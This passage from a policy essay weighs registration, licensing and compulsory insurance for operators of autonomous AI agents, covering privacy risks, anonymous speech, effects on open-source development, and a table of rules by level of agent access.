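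A register of operators would itself be a risk. It would reveal who has software connected to their bank, email and files, which a hijacker would want to know. Chan, Kolt and colleagues mention database leaks and overreaching governments, and Chan, Wei and colleagues add harassment and the loss of whistleblowers' anonymity. The FCC publishes amateur radio licensees' names and mailing addresses online, but a register need not disclose that much. The drone scheme, Remote ID, shows the public a number instead of a name, which is part of what makes it tolerable. A federal appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to it in 2022.

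Anonymous speech is a more serious concern. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law requiring people to register before publishing through an agent would look uncomfortably similar, especially if the authorities could refuse or cancel registration. The best reply is to require registration for activities other than publishing, such as sending thousands of unsolicited emails or moving money. That would cover Dana's agent but not MJ Rathbun, so Shambaugh would still depend on subpoenas. Any easy remedy for him may also be available to people who want to unmask a critic.

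Licensing could also damage open-source development. The people who improve OpenClaw can't check whether each downloader has a licence. If they risked punishment for supplying unlicensed operators, many would stop publishing, while large companies could afford the lawyers. A rule that applies only to accounts on platforms leaves developers free to share code. But it also gives platforms more power over which agents people can use, and a large shop might use the security check as a pretext to block agents that compare its prices with a rival's. Warner's draft tries to prevent this by requiring fair terms and letting a rejected provider appeal to the FTC.

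### Matching the rules to the access

The case for registration, licensing or insurance depends on what the agent can do to strangers. The options compare roughly as follows across the three tiers of access.

| Tier | Identification | Registration | Licence | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports | Optional | Not worth the privacy cost | No | No |
| Acts with approval | Useful where a platform asks for it | The platform account is usually enough | No | Optional |
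| Acts unattended | Worth requiring for bulk messages and payments | Name held privately for those same activities | Questions at installation, but no exam | Required only if cover exists and the agent could cause serious physical damage |

A licence or public ID wouldn't stop a read-only agent from leaking a friend's message, and a register would create another collection of private data. In the middle tier, the operator has already approved each important action, and the platform usually knows which account acted.

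There is a reasonable case for registration only when agents act unattended, and even then it makes more sense to require it for particular activities than for the agent itself. Dana could run her agent overnight without telling anybody, but an email provider would require a verified name before letting it write to thousands of strangers. The provider could keep the name itself, so there would be no national list to steal. If that rule had existed, the limit on unverified accounts would have helped the twelve more than a record of Dana's name.

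Compulsory insurance is easiest to justify for an agent that controls a boiler or a vehicle, because insurers already know how to price injuries and property damage. Before requiring insurance for purely financial losses, a legislature would have to decide that operators are liable for them. Otherwise, operators would pay premiums for policies that never compensated the people who lost money.
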